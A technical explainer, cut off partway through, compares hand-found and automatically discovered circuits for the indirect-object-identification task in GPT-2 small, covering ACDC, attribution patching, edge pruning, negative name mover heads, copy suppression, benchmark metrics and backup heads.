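# Where automated circuit discovery and hand-found circuits disagree: components added and components left out

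## How circuits are found by hand and by automated search

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks compute their answers. A main object of study is the circuit, a small part of a network that carries out one task. Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand, through long series of experiments on a single model. Since 2023, they have also had programs that search for circuits automatically. When both approaches are applied to the same task in the same model, the results often differ. The program selects some parts that the manual circuit lacks (added components) and leaves out others that it contains (omitted components). To judge these differences, readers need to know something about how each procedure works and what it cannot detect.

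### Heads, MLPs and edges

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a transformer. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Two kinds of component, attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), read from the residual stream and add their output back to it. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, and copies information from those with high weight. An MLP works on one position at a time and transforms the information already there. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final position into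 a score, or logit, for every token it might produce next.

An attention head takes three inputs from the residual stream, which it uses to compute its queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine the attention weights, and the values supply the content the head copies. An earlier component can therefore change where a later head attends or what it copies.

Because every component adds its output to the same stream, the input to any component is the sum of the token embeddings (the initial contents of the stream) and the outputs of all earlier components. This lets researchers treat the model as a graph, with an edge from each component to each later one, and a circuit as a subgraph. They can then change what travels along one edge while leaving the others alone. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, though the number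 depends on how finely one divides the heads.

The basic experiment is ablation, in which researchers replace the activation (the output) of a component or an edge and see how the model's answer changes. The replacement can be zero, an average over many prompts, or the value from one other prompt. Researchers call the last method activation patching and the other prompt the corrupted prompt.

### The IOI task and how researchers traced its circuit

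The best-known manual circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences about two people, one of whom gives the other something. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). It can be solved in three steps: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The token positions have short labels: IO is the indirect object (Mary), S1 and S2 are the first and second occurrences of the subject (John), S1+1 is the token right after S1, and END is the last token of the prompt.

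Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They mainly measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for IO minus its score for S. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

To find the components responsible, they developed a technique called path patching. Ordinary ablation of a head mixes its direct influence on some later component with all the influence that passes through other heads on the way. Path patching separates the two. It needs a sender (one head) and a receiver (for example the queries of a later head, or the final logits), and runs as follows:

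1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and on a matching prompt with three unrelated names, and store the activations from both runs.
2. Run the IOI prompt again with every head held at its stored value, except the sender, which gets its value from the three-name prompt. MLPs and layer norms (rescaling steps) recompute as usual.
3. Record the input that the receiver gets in this run.
4. Run the IOI prompt one last time, insert the recorded input at the receiver, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

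The three-name prompt keeps the grammar of the sentence but has no repeated name, so it lacks the information needed for the task. If the logit difference falls sharply, the path from sender to receiver carried some of that information. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Because the MLPs recompute, a "direct" effect includes anything that MLPs between the two heads do to the signal. The automated methods treat each MLP as a separate component, so they represent the same flow as separate edges into and out of an MLP.

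Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. With the logits as receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 at END caused a large drop in the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 caused a large rise. The first three heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the IO token. When the researchers simulated what each of these heads would write if it attended fully to a given name, that name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these three Name Mover Heads. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend in the same way but lower the score of the name they attend to.

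To learn why the Name Movers attend to Mary and not to John, the researchers patched paths from earlier heads into the Name Movers' queries. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. Patching all four at once shifted the Name Movers' attention towards S1, so the researchers named them S-Inhibition Heads. Further experiments separated two signals in their output, one for which name was repeated ($S_{tok}$) and one for where it first appeared ($S_{pos}$). The position signal had more than twice the effect of the name signal, with a logit difference close to $2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$, where each variable is 1 for an intact signal and −1 for an inverted one.

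The S-Inhibition Heads attend to S2, so information about S1 must already be there. Two kinds of head put it there. Duplicate Token Heads attend from S2 to S1. Induction Heads attend from S2 to the token after S1, and they rely on Previous Token Heads, which have already copied information about John onto that token. The researchers found three heads with blurrier attention patterns (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) only when they used the S-Inhibition Heads' keys as the receiver. The last eight heads on the list are backup heads, which they found when they ablated the Name Movers.

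| Class | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | Copy information about the subject onto the next token |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | Attend to S1; signal that the name is a repeat and where it first stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | Give the same signal by way of S1+1 |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | Attend to S2; turn the Name Movers' attention away from the subject |
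| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | Attend to the remaining name and raise its score |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | Attend to the same name and lower its score |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | END | Move names mainly when the Name Movers are ablated |

The circuit published by Wang and colleagues (2023) has 26 heads in seven classes. The abstract in the paper's conference record gives 28, but later work that reconstructs the circuit also finds 26.

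The circuit consists only of attention heads. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on MLPs, layer norms or embeddings when tracing it, reasoning that only heads move information between positions. They ran a few side experiments on MLPs and left the rest to future work. Any MLP in an automated circuit for this task therefore automatically counts as an added component.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

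Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for testing a hypothesized list of heads. All three involve running a circuit $C$ on its own, which they did by replacing the activation of every head outside it with that head's average over three-name prompts from the same template. They used averages rather than zeros because later components may depend on the usual level of an activation, and zeros had given noisy results. $F(C)$ is the circuit's average logit difference when run this way, and $F(M)$ is the whole model's average logit difference.

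Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, measured here by the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$. For the 26-head circuit, the gap was 0.46, or 13% of $F(M)$, which was 3.56.

Completeness guards against a circuit that works but leaves out part of the machinery. Suppose that a model solves a task by two identical routes in parallel, either of which is enough. A circuit with one route is perfectly faithful, but remove that route from both circuit and model and they come apart, since the model still has the other. Completeness therefore requires that for every set of heads $K$ inside the circuit the score

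$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

stays small. There are too many sets to check them all. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and the scores were small. They then searched greedily for the worst sets they could find, and the score went as high as 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

Minimality is the requirement that every part be needed. For each head $v$ there must be some set $K$ of other heads such that removing $v$ as well makes a clear difference:

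$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Removing each of the 26 heads changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in at least one such knockout. This threshold is low, and a few heads only just meet it. Removing 9.0 after a group of other heads moved the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. Changes in either direction count, so the Name Mover 9.6 met the threshold in a test where removing it raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. A head can thus belong to the manual circuit because of its effect when other heads are missing, even if removing it from the intact model would change very little.

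Wang and colleagues also built a naive circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative heads and the three blurry ones. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit, so faithfulness alone gives no reason to prefer 26 heads to 13. The reason to include the other 13 is completeness. The naive circuit did worse than the full one on random sets and on whole classes, though both circuits did about equally badly on the greedy sets. Adding those heads would not improve the score in a search that optimises something like faithfulness.

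### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers find circuits by hand. They choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, and decide which units to treat as the components of the graph. Then they patch repeatedly until they have removed everything that seems unnecessary. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates the patching, but researchers still have to interpret the parts that remain.

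The program starts with the full graph $G$ as its working circuit $H$. It goes through the components from the output back to the input, and at each one it tries out the incoming edges in turn. To try an edge, it replaces the activation on that edge with its value on the corrupted prompt, runs the model, and compares the output with that of the intact model. The comparison uses KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are over the whole vocabulary. If $H_{new}$ is the working circuit without the edge, ACDC removes the edge for good when

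$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H_{new}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

The automated search removes an edge if doing so worsens the match with the full model by less than the threshold $\tau$. The user sets $\tau$, which controls the size of the resulting circuit. A run on IOI with $\tau = 0.0575$ kept edges among only nine heads, all of which are among the 26 in the circuit found by hand. Another run with $\tau = 0.00398$ kept 443 edges.

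This search is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders an edge it has removed, and it runs each test on a model that already lacks the removed edges. The result can therefore depend on the order of the tests. Conmy and colleagues tested later layers before earlier ones and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones, and in one of their tasks the order changed the result. The program also accepts metrics other than KL divergence, such as logit difference, and changing the metric can change the circuit it finds.

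Conmy and colleagues judged ACDC by whether it recovered the edges of circuits that people had already found. David Bau says on Bau Lab's *Automatic Circuit Discovery* page that the idea that circuit discovery can be automated and graded against known circuits has mattered more than the algorithm. But this grading counts every added edge as a false positive and every omitted edge as a miss, whatever the reason. For IOI, the reference circuit is also partly a reconstruction. Wang and colleagues tested heads and selected paths between them but did not publish a full list of edges. Conmy and colleagues made one by connecting every head in one class to every head in each class linked to it, and by adding all connections between those heads and the MLPs. The result has 1,041 edges, many of which nobody had tested individually.

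### Edge attribution patching: estimating the effect from a gradient

ACDC needs a fresh run of the model for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced those runs with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching or EAP, gives each edge the score

$$\Delta_e L = (e_{corr} - e_{clean})^{\top} \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{clean}}$$

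Here $e_{clean}$ and $e_{corr}$ are the edge's activations on the original and corrupted prompts, and $L$ is the metric, such as the logit difference. The bracketed term is how far patching would move the activation, and the gradient is the rate at which the metric changes as the activation begins to move. Their product is the change in the metric that patching would cause if that rate stayed constant. Scoring all the edges takes one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. EAP averages the scores over many pairs of prompts, ranks the edges by absolute value and keeps the top $k$, where the user chooses $k$.

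EAP's estimate is good where the metric is nearly linear between the two activations and poor where it curves. It fails completely for KL divergence at the clean prompt, because the divergence between the model and itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is zero for every edge. Syed and colleagues therefore used task metrics such as the logit difference. Comparing EAP with a default run of ACDC thus also means comparing the logit difference, which covers two names, with KL divergence, which covers the whole vocabulary.

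EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, deals with the flat spots. IG stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring how much each input token contributes to an output. An edge can matter a great deal and still have a gradient near zero at the clean prompt, if the metric is flat there and only changes further along. EAP-IG therefore measures the gradient at several points between the corrupted and the clean input and takes the average. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ the score is

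$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top} \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\left(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $z_v$ is the input of $v$, and $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts. The model runs on the clean prompt at $k = m$ and on a blend of the clean and corrupted prompts at lower values of $k$. Hanna and colleagues found that $m = 5$ steps were enough. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence as the metric, because the blended inputs give it a non-zero gradient.

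Hanna and colleagues also built the circuit with a greedy search instead of taking the top-scoring edges, then deleted any component left without an incoming or an outgoing edge. They graded the result by faithfulness rather than by its overlap with a manual circuit. If $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's scores on clean and corrupted prompts and $p$ is the circuit's score, normalised faithfulness is $(p - b')/(b - b')$, so 1 is a perfect match. They aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the model's edges and at least 85% of its performance. A version of EAP-IG has the best average result on MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026).

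### Mask learning: choosing all edges together

EAP and EAP-IG score each edge as though the rest of the model were intact. ACDC takes account of the edges it has already removed but not of those it will remove later. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, treat the choice as one optimisation problem instead. Among all subgraphs $C$ that are sparse enough, they look for the one whose output is closest to that of the full model $G$:

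$$\min_C \; \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(p_G \,\|\, p_C)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 - \frac{|C|}{|G|} \geq c$$

The number of possible subgraphs is far too large to search directly. Edge Pruning gives every edge from $j$ to $i$ a mask $\mu_{ji}$ that can take any value between 0 and 1, and feeds component $i$ the input

$$\sum_{j < i} \left( \mu_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - \mu_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \right)$$

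where $y_j$ is the current output of component $j$ (with $j = 0$ for the token embeddings) and $\tilde{y}_j$ its output on the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 leaves the edge alone, a mask of 0 corrupts it fully, and anything in between is a mixture. The model's own weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together, with a penalty that pushes towards a target level of sparsity, and a second set of masks can switch off all the outgoing edges of a component at once. When training ends, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1, for example at a cut-off of 0.5.

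On IOI prompts from many templates, Edge Pruning found a circuit with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method at equal faithfulness. This sparsity is a drawback if the aim is a full account of the mechanism, because when two edges have the same function, the sparsity penalty favours keeping only one. The method therefore tends towards circuits that fail the completeness criterion. Subnetwork probing, which Conmy and colleagues adapted as a rival to ACDC, is a coarser form of mask learning that learns one mask per component and none for the edges.

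### Gap, artifact or a different question

When a program and a manual circuit disagree, there are three possible verdicts.

When automated search includes a component that the hand-found circuit lacks, the model may use that component for the behaviour and the manual account may have missed it. The researchers may never have tested it, or its effect may have fallen below their cut-off.

A disagreement between circuits may be an artifact of the method's objective, approximation, threshold or search order rather than a difference in the model. Even repeated runs of ACDC can differ in this way. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran it repeatedly on a simple copying task in five Pythia models, varying only how common the tokens in the prompts were, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits differed in their edges, even between runs under the same conditions. Yet edges particular to one condition also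 helped in the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Each run apparently returned one of several interchangeable subgraphs. The task was not IOI, but where a model has that much redundancy, a component that appears in one circuit and not in another is weak evidence of a different mechanism.

Finally, the researchers may have asked different questions, in which case both circuits can be right. Using different corrupted prompts is enough to cause this. Wang and colleagues replaced all the names, while Hanna and colleagues, in their version of IOI, changed only the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally". GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the clean and corrupted prompts produce identical activations before that word, and patching those activations has no effect. The Previous Token Heads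 act at S1+1, before the change, so no search with this corrupted prompt can detect what they do there, however accurate its scores. The search finds the components that respond to a change in the repeated name, whereas the manual circuit also contains those that process the earlier part of the sentence. Differences in granularity can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues assigned each head to a token position, while ACDC usually treats a head as one unit across all positions.

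The manual circuit may itself be wrong. Conmy and colleagues, who used such circuits as ground truth, warned that these circuits probably contain superfluous edges and lack more important ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they did not understand what determines the attention patterns of the S-Inhibition Heads in their circuit, and that they skipped some checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads for lack of time. They also found sets of heads that showed the circuit was incomplete, but these sets mixed members of several classes and had no obvious interpretation, so the team could not tell what was missing.

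## Negative heads that automated searches leave out

Automated searches of the IOI task often omit heads 10.7 and 11.10, the two Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the score of the name that the Name Movers favour. To check that they do this for names in general, Wang and colleagues repeated their Name Mover simulation with the sign reversed. The name was among the top five tokens in 98% of samples, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculated that the heads help the model "hedge", which would reduce its loss when it makes a mistake.

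### Why a search for a high logit difference removes them

When ACDC uses logit difference as its metric, it removes an edge if doing so lowers the logit difference by less than the threshold $\tau$. Removing the edge from a negative head to the output raises the logit difference, so ACDC removes that edge at any positive $\tau$, even though lowering $\tau$ normally keeps weaker components in the circuit. Once a head has no outgoing edges, its incoming edges cannot affect the output, so ACDC removes them too.

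KL divergence works differently, because it rises when the circuit departs from the model in either direction. A made-up example shows the effect. Suppose that the vocabulary has only three entries, Mary, John and one other word, and that the intact model gives them logits of 3, 0 and 3. Each probability is proportional to $e$ raised to the logit, so Mary gets 49%. Now remove a negative head that had been subtracting 2 from Mary's logit. Mary's probability rises to 88%, and the divergence from the intact model is

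$$0.488 \ln\frac{0.488}{0.876} + 0.024 \ln\frac{0.024}{0.006} + 0.488 \ln\frac{0.488}{0.118} \approx 0.44$$

The table compares this with the removal of a weaker negative head, one that subtracts only 0.5.

| | Mary's logit | Mary's probability | Logit difference | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3 | 49% | 3 | 0 |
| Without a head that subtracts 2 | 5 | 88% | 5 | 0.44 |
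| Without a head that subtracts 0.5 | 3.5 | 61% | 3.5 | 0.031 |

A search that maximises logit difference drops both heads because each removal raises the score. A search that uses KL divergence with $\tau = 0.0575$ keeps the stronger head and drops the weaker one. With $\tau = 0.00398$, it keeps both. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logit, so a head with a quarter of the effect produces about a fourteenth of the divergence. A high threshold can therefore remove a weak negative head under KL divergence too, but it would also remove an equally weak helpful head, since removing a head that adds 0.5 to Mary's logit would give the same divergence of 0.031.

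### What ACDC finds at different thresholds

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on 50 IOI prompts from a single template, with three-name prompts as the corrupted versions. With KL divergence as the metric and a threshold of $\tau = 0.0575$, ACDC found a circuit with nine heads, none of them negative. At $\tau = 0.00398$, it found both negative heads, but the circuit now had 443 of the graph's 32,923 edges and included many heads that the hand-found circuit lacks, such as 9.2 and 11.11. With logit difference as the metric, ACDC did not find the negative heads at any threshold.

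The choice of metric also affected how well ACDC recovered the whole manual circuit. Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold and compared the share of the manual circuit's edges the search recovered with the share of other edges it wrongly included. They summarised the results as the area under a curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On IOI, ACDC scored 0.869 with KL divergence and 0.589 with logit difference. Missing two of the 26 heads cannot explain a fall that large on its own, so the change of metric must also have affected other parts of the circuit.

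Conmy and colleagues tested a rule that keeps every edge whose removal changes the logit difference by more than $\tau$ in either direction. This rule should in principle protect a strong negative head, but it recovered the IOI circuit much less well than KL divergence did, and less well than plain logit difference.

Another fix is to have ACDC match the model's own logit difference instead of maximizing it. This proved unstable, because whether ACDC keeps an edge then depends on the working circuit's logit difference when it tests that edge. If the circuit is above the model's value, removing a helpful edge brings it closer to the target, so ACDC discards the edge. ACDC would keep the same edge if the circuit were below the target. In one run of an early modified version, the working circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the model's was about 3.55.

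The same preference for high scores also produces circuits that do the task far better than the model does. When Conmy and colleagues optimised logit difference on IOI, some circuits scored more than 15, compared with 4.11 for the whole model and 3.24 for the manual circuit, which contains both negative heads. A logit difference of 4.11 means that the model gives "Mary" about 60 times the probability of "John". At 15, the ratio is more than three million. Only circuits without a large number of edges scored this high. Conmy and colleagues preferred KL divergence partly because of this over-optimisation, and described it as the least flawed of the metrics they tried.

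### Signed and absolute edge scores

A similar choice arises with attribution methods such as EAP and EAP-IG, because their edge scores are signed. If a positive score means that an edge helps the correct answer, ranking by signed score puts the edges from negative heads at the very bottom, below thousands of edges that do nothing, whereas ranking by absolute value puts them near the top.

Hanna and colleagues ranked edges by absolute value to keep components that matter because they hurt performance, though they noted that signed scores would have given circuits that performed better. Component-level methods can also rank by absolute value. Conmy and colleagues adapted an older pruning technique that ranks heads by the absolute size of their estimated effect. When logit difference was the metric, it recovered the IOI circuit better than ACDC did, with an area under the curve of 0.836.

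Ranking edges by absolute score can also cause problems when the circuit has to be small. In a hypothetical model, six edges have scores of 3.0, −2.0, −1.5, 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which add up to the whole model's logit difference of 3.4. A circuit of the three edges with the highest signed scores has a logit difference of 5.7, well above the model's. A circuit of the three edges with the largest absolute scores keeps both negative edges and only one positive edge, so its logit difference is −0.5, and it gives the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

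Attribution methods may also miss negative heads when the metric is KL divergence. In one of Hanna and colleagues' tasks, GPT-2 small had to name a category, for example by continuing "diamonds, and other" with "gems". Using KL divergence, EAP-IG found a circuit of 2,000 edges that fully matched the model's performance on this task. Circuits built from exact patching scores, which EAP-IG approximates, did not fully match it. Hanna and colleagues warned that EAP-IG might have achieved this by missing important heads with a negative effect.

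### One score for performance, another for matching the model

People who call a circuit faithful may mean that it performs the task well, or that it reproduces what the model does, including its failures. The project page for *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark for circuit discovery, scores the two meanings separately. Both scores use Hanna and colleagues' normalised faithfulness, $f$, which is based on the logit difference, so a circuit with $f = 1$ has the same logit difference as the model. The benchmark computes $f$ for nine circuits, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's size, and plots it against size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

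$f$ can rise above 1, and a higher CPR always counts as an improvement, so a method can raise its CPR by leaving out negative heads. CMD penalises a method for overshooting 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports how several methods did on hidden test prompts in a community competition based on the benchmark. The table gives some of its IOI results for GPT-2 small and for Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google. The last row is a competition entry that selects edges from EAP-IG scores in a new way.

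| Method | GPT-2 small, CPR | GPT-2 small, CMD | Gemma-2, CPR | Gemma-2, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 1.29 | 0.06 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 | 3.20 | 0.04 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 1.89 | 0.02 | 3.01 | 0.04 |

A CPR above 1 is possible only if some circuits outperform the whole model, and every method in the table has a CPR above 1 on IOI. EAP-IG has circuits that far outperform Gemma-2 and also a CMD close to zero because the benchmark uses the same estimates to build separate circuits for each metric. It ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. According to Arad and colleagues, CPR may be more useful for finding circuits that make the model do well, and CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour.

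Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried to correct absolute ranking's tendency to pick too many negative edges by introducing a positive-negative ratio, $r$. For a circuit limited to $k$ edges, their method first takes the $r \cdot k$ edges with the highest positive scores, then fills the remaining places by absolute value, with edges of either sign. The ratio therefore sets a minimum share of positive edges. In the six-edge example above, a ratio of two-thirds selects the edges with scores of 3.0, 1.4 and −2.0. The circuit's logit difference is then 2.4, which is closer to the model's 3.4 than under either of the simpler rules.

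On validation prompts for IOI in GPT-2 small, the ratio lowered CMD from 0.041 to 0.022. Across six combinations of model and task, it improved CMD in three and worsened it in three. The best ratio varied between models and tasks, so the researchers tuned it separately for each.

Nikankin and colleagues also found that the sign of an edge's score is not always reliable. They recomputed the EAP-IG scores for IOI in GPT-2 small on ten resampled sets of prompts, and 9.1% of the edges had positive scores in some sets and negative scores in others. Filtering out the edges with unstable scores produced circuits that performed better on the validation prompts (CPR rose from 2.93 to 3.19) but matched the model less closely (CMD worsened from 0.041 to 0.097).

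A circuit can have a CMD near zero and still lack the negative heads. CMD compares only the logit difference, which a circuit can match by leaving out both a negative head and a helpful head of similar strength. The naive 13-head circuit that Wang and colleagues built had no negative heads, yet it came closer to the model's logit difference than the full manual circuit did. Tuning the ratio of positive to negative edges controls how many negative edges a circuit may have, but someone still has to check which heads they come from.

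### What head 10.7 does in ordinary text

There is more reason to treat these omissions as errors if the negative heads have an identifiable function in the model. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open reproduction of GPT-2's training data, instead of on IOI prompts, and concluded that its main role is to suppress copying. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because the word is already in the text. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, so the model can predict "war" instead.

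The researchers first looked at how the head behaves on real text. They sampled from the 5% of predictions on which 10.7 had the greatest effect, which accounted for half of its total benefit to the model. They counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- A word from earlier in the text was among the model's ten most confident predictions just before the head acted.
- The word was one of the two tokens that the head attended to most.
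- It was also among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most.

Of the sampled predictions, 80% met all three.

They then examined the head's weights directly and found that, for 84.70% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to the token would make it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. They also gave the head a query that represented a confident prediction of one token and compared its attention to every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the strongest match was with the predicted token. The match was much weaker when the query represented a token's presence in the text instead of a prediction of it. Head 10.7 therefore responds to the model's predictions and not only to repeated words.

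To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else from it. They kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from that output they kept only the part that lowered the score of the token in question. They compared the result with an ablation that replaced the head's whole direct effect with its average:

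$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{reduced head}}}{D_{\text{full ablation}}}$$

Each $D$ is the average KL divergence from the intact model. The reduced head preserved 76.9% of the effect. Restricting only where the head reads from preserved 95.2%, while restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained effect is in the head's output. The account also does not predict exactly when or how strongly the head will suppress a word.

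Copy suppression explains the negative heads that Wang and colleagues found on IOI. The Name Movers in layer 9 predict "Mary", a word that is already in the prompt, and this triggers head 10.7 in the next layer to suppress it. Since the negative heads respond to the Name Movers' output, the edges between them are part of the computation. Keeping those edges doesn't help a search that maximises logit difference, because cutting them weakens the suppression and raises the score.

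Head 11.10 also suppresses copying, but it has less to suppress once 10.7 has lowered a word's score. If researchers ablate 10.7, 11.10 often does more of the suppression. Up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the model's loss passes through 11.10. Removing one head therefore tends to understate how much they suppress together, so a search with a coarse threshold can more easily drop them one after the other.

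The behaviour also appears outside IOI and in other models. Head 10.7 suppressed the correct continuation more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small on repeated sequences of random tokens. In GPT-2 Medium, the two heads whose weights most clearly show the same attention pattern are among the three most negative heads on IOI. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker instances in the Pythia models.

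McDougall and colleagues also looked for evidence on Wang and colleagues' suggestion that negative heads hedge the model's predictions. Most heads in GPT-2 small make its predictions more confident, but head 10.7 stands out for reducing the model's overconfidence. This fits the hedging idea, but McDougall and colleagues caution that better calibration may be a side effect. The heads may instead have formed during training to correct naive copying by earlier layers.

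### Whether a circuit for the task may omit them

It is reasonable to argue that heads that make the model worse at identifying the indirect object do not belong in a circuit for IOI. Head 10.7 does not help the model work out that the answer is Mary. It acts on a prediction that the Name Movers have already made, and it would do much the same with a repeated word in any other text. If a researcher wants to know which components find the answer, a circuit without 10.7 and 11.10 can be a good one, and CPR is a reasonable way to grade it.

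Head 10.7's generality is a weak reason for leaving it out. Induction heads also work on many kinds of text, and the manual circuit includes them because the model uses them on this task. By the same standard, 10.7 belongs in the circuit, since its output depends on which name the Name Movers predict and has a large direct effect on the logit difference.

The reply also doesn't specify when a circuit performs the task well enough. If the aim is only to raise the logit difference, a circuit that scores 15 is better than one that scores 4, even though the model itself never behaves that way. A researcher who studied such a circuit to learn how confident GPT-2 is would be badly misled. On IOI prompts, the model gives the correct name an average probability of only 49%, partly because the negative heads lower it.

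The reply that the two methods answer different questions also doesn't cover the ACDC run with $\tau = 0.0575$. That run used KL divergence, which rewards matching the model's output rather than maximising performance. It missed the negative heads because the threshold was too high, and the run with a lower threshold found them. When the metric is logit difference, the objective itself causes the omission. In both cases the omission is an artifact of the method and gives no reason to remove the heads from the manual circuit. The two methods answer different questions only when the researcher has deliberately set out to find the components that help.

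A circuit that leaves out the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also cannot fully reproduce how the model compensates when researchers ablate the Name Movers, however well the circuit performs on intact prompts. The ablation removes most of what the two heads were suppressing, and McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to the resulting drop in suppression.

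## Backup heads and other redundant components

Automated searches also have trouble finding the eight Backup Name Mover Heads in the manual IOI circuit. Switching to another metric helps them find the negative heads but not the backup heads. The backup heads have little effect on the answer while the Name Movers are working, so a search of the intact model has little to detect.

### The knockout that exposed the backup heads

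Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any Name Movers, since each class in their circuit had several members. They ablated all three known Name Movers together and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. With those heads still ablated, they remeasured each head's direct effect on the logits. Heads that had previously raised the logit difference slightly were now the main contributors, and the negative head 10.7 now raised it too. They kept the eight heads that had an effect above 2% and did not yet belong to a class. They described this choice as arbitrary and reported that the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

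Of the eight heads, four (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) attend and copy much as the Name Movers do. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 favours the subject, and 9.7 attends to S2 and suppresses the name there.

Heads 9.0 and 9.7 cannot be backups in the strict sense, because ablating 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 cannot change their output. All the heads in layer 9 read the same input, and 10.0 is in a later layer. If 9.0 and 9.7 have a larger direct effect after the knockout, the change must come from the MLPs or layer norm that process their output.

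The backup heads together matter a good deal once the Name Movers are gone. Removing all three Name Movers from the manual circuit left a logit difference of 2.11. Also removing six of the backup heads, one after another, lowered it to 0.81.

A search of the intact model never performs this knockout. ACDC does remove edges cumulatively, but its usual order of tests makes the backup heads harder to find. Among the edges into the output, it tests those from the six backup heads in layers 10 and 11 before those from any of the three Name Movers.

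Some backup heads are still detectable without the knockout. Contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T), an automated method from Hsu and colleagues, ranked heads 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10 highly in its first pass. These heads are therefore not completely inactive in the intact model, and a method that misses them may be less sensitive.

### Why a search keeps only one input of an OR gate

The simplest kind of redundancy is an OR gate, which gives the same output whether one or both of its inputs are on. A network can build one from a ReLU, a function that returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

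$$f(x, y) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$$

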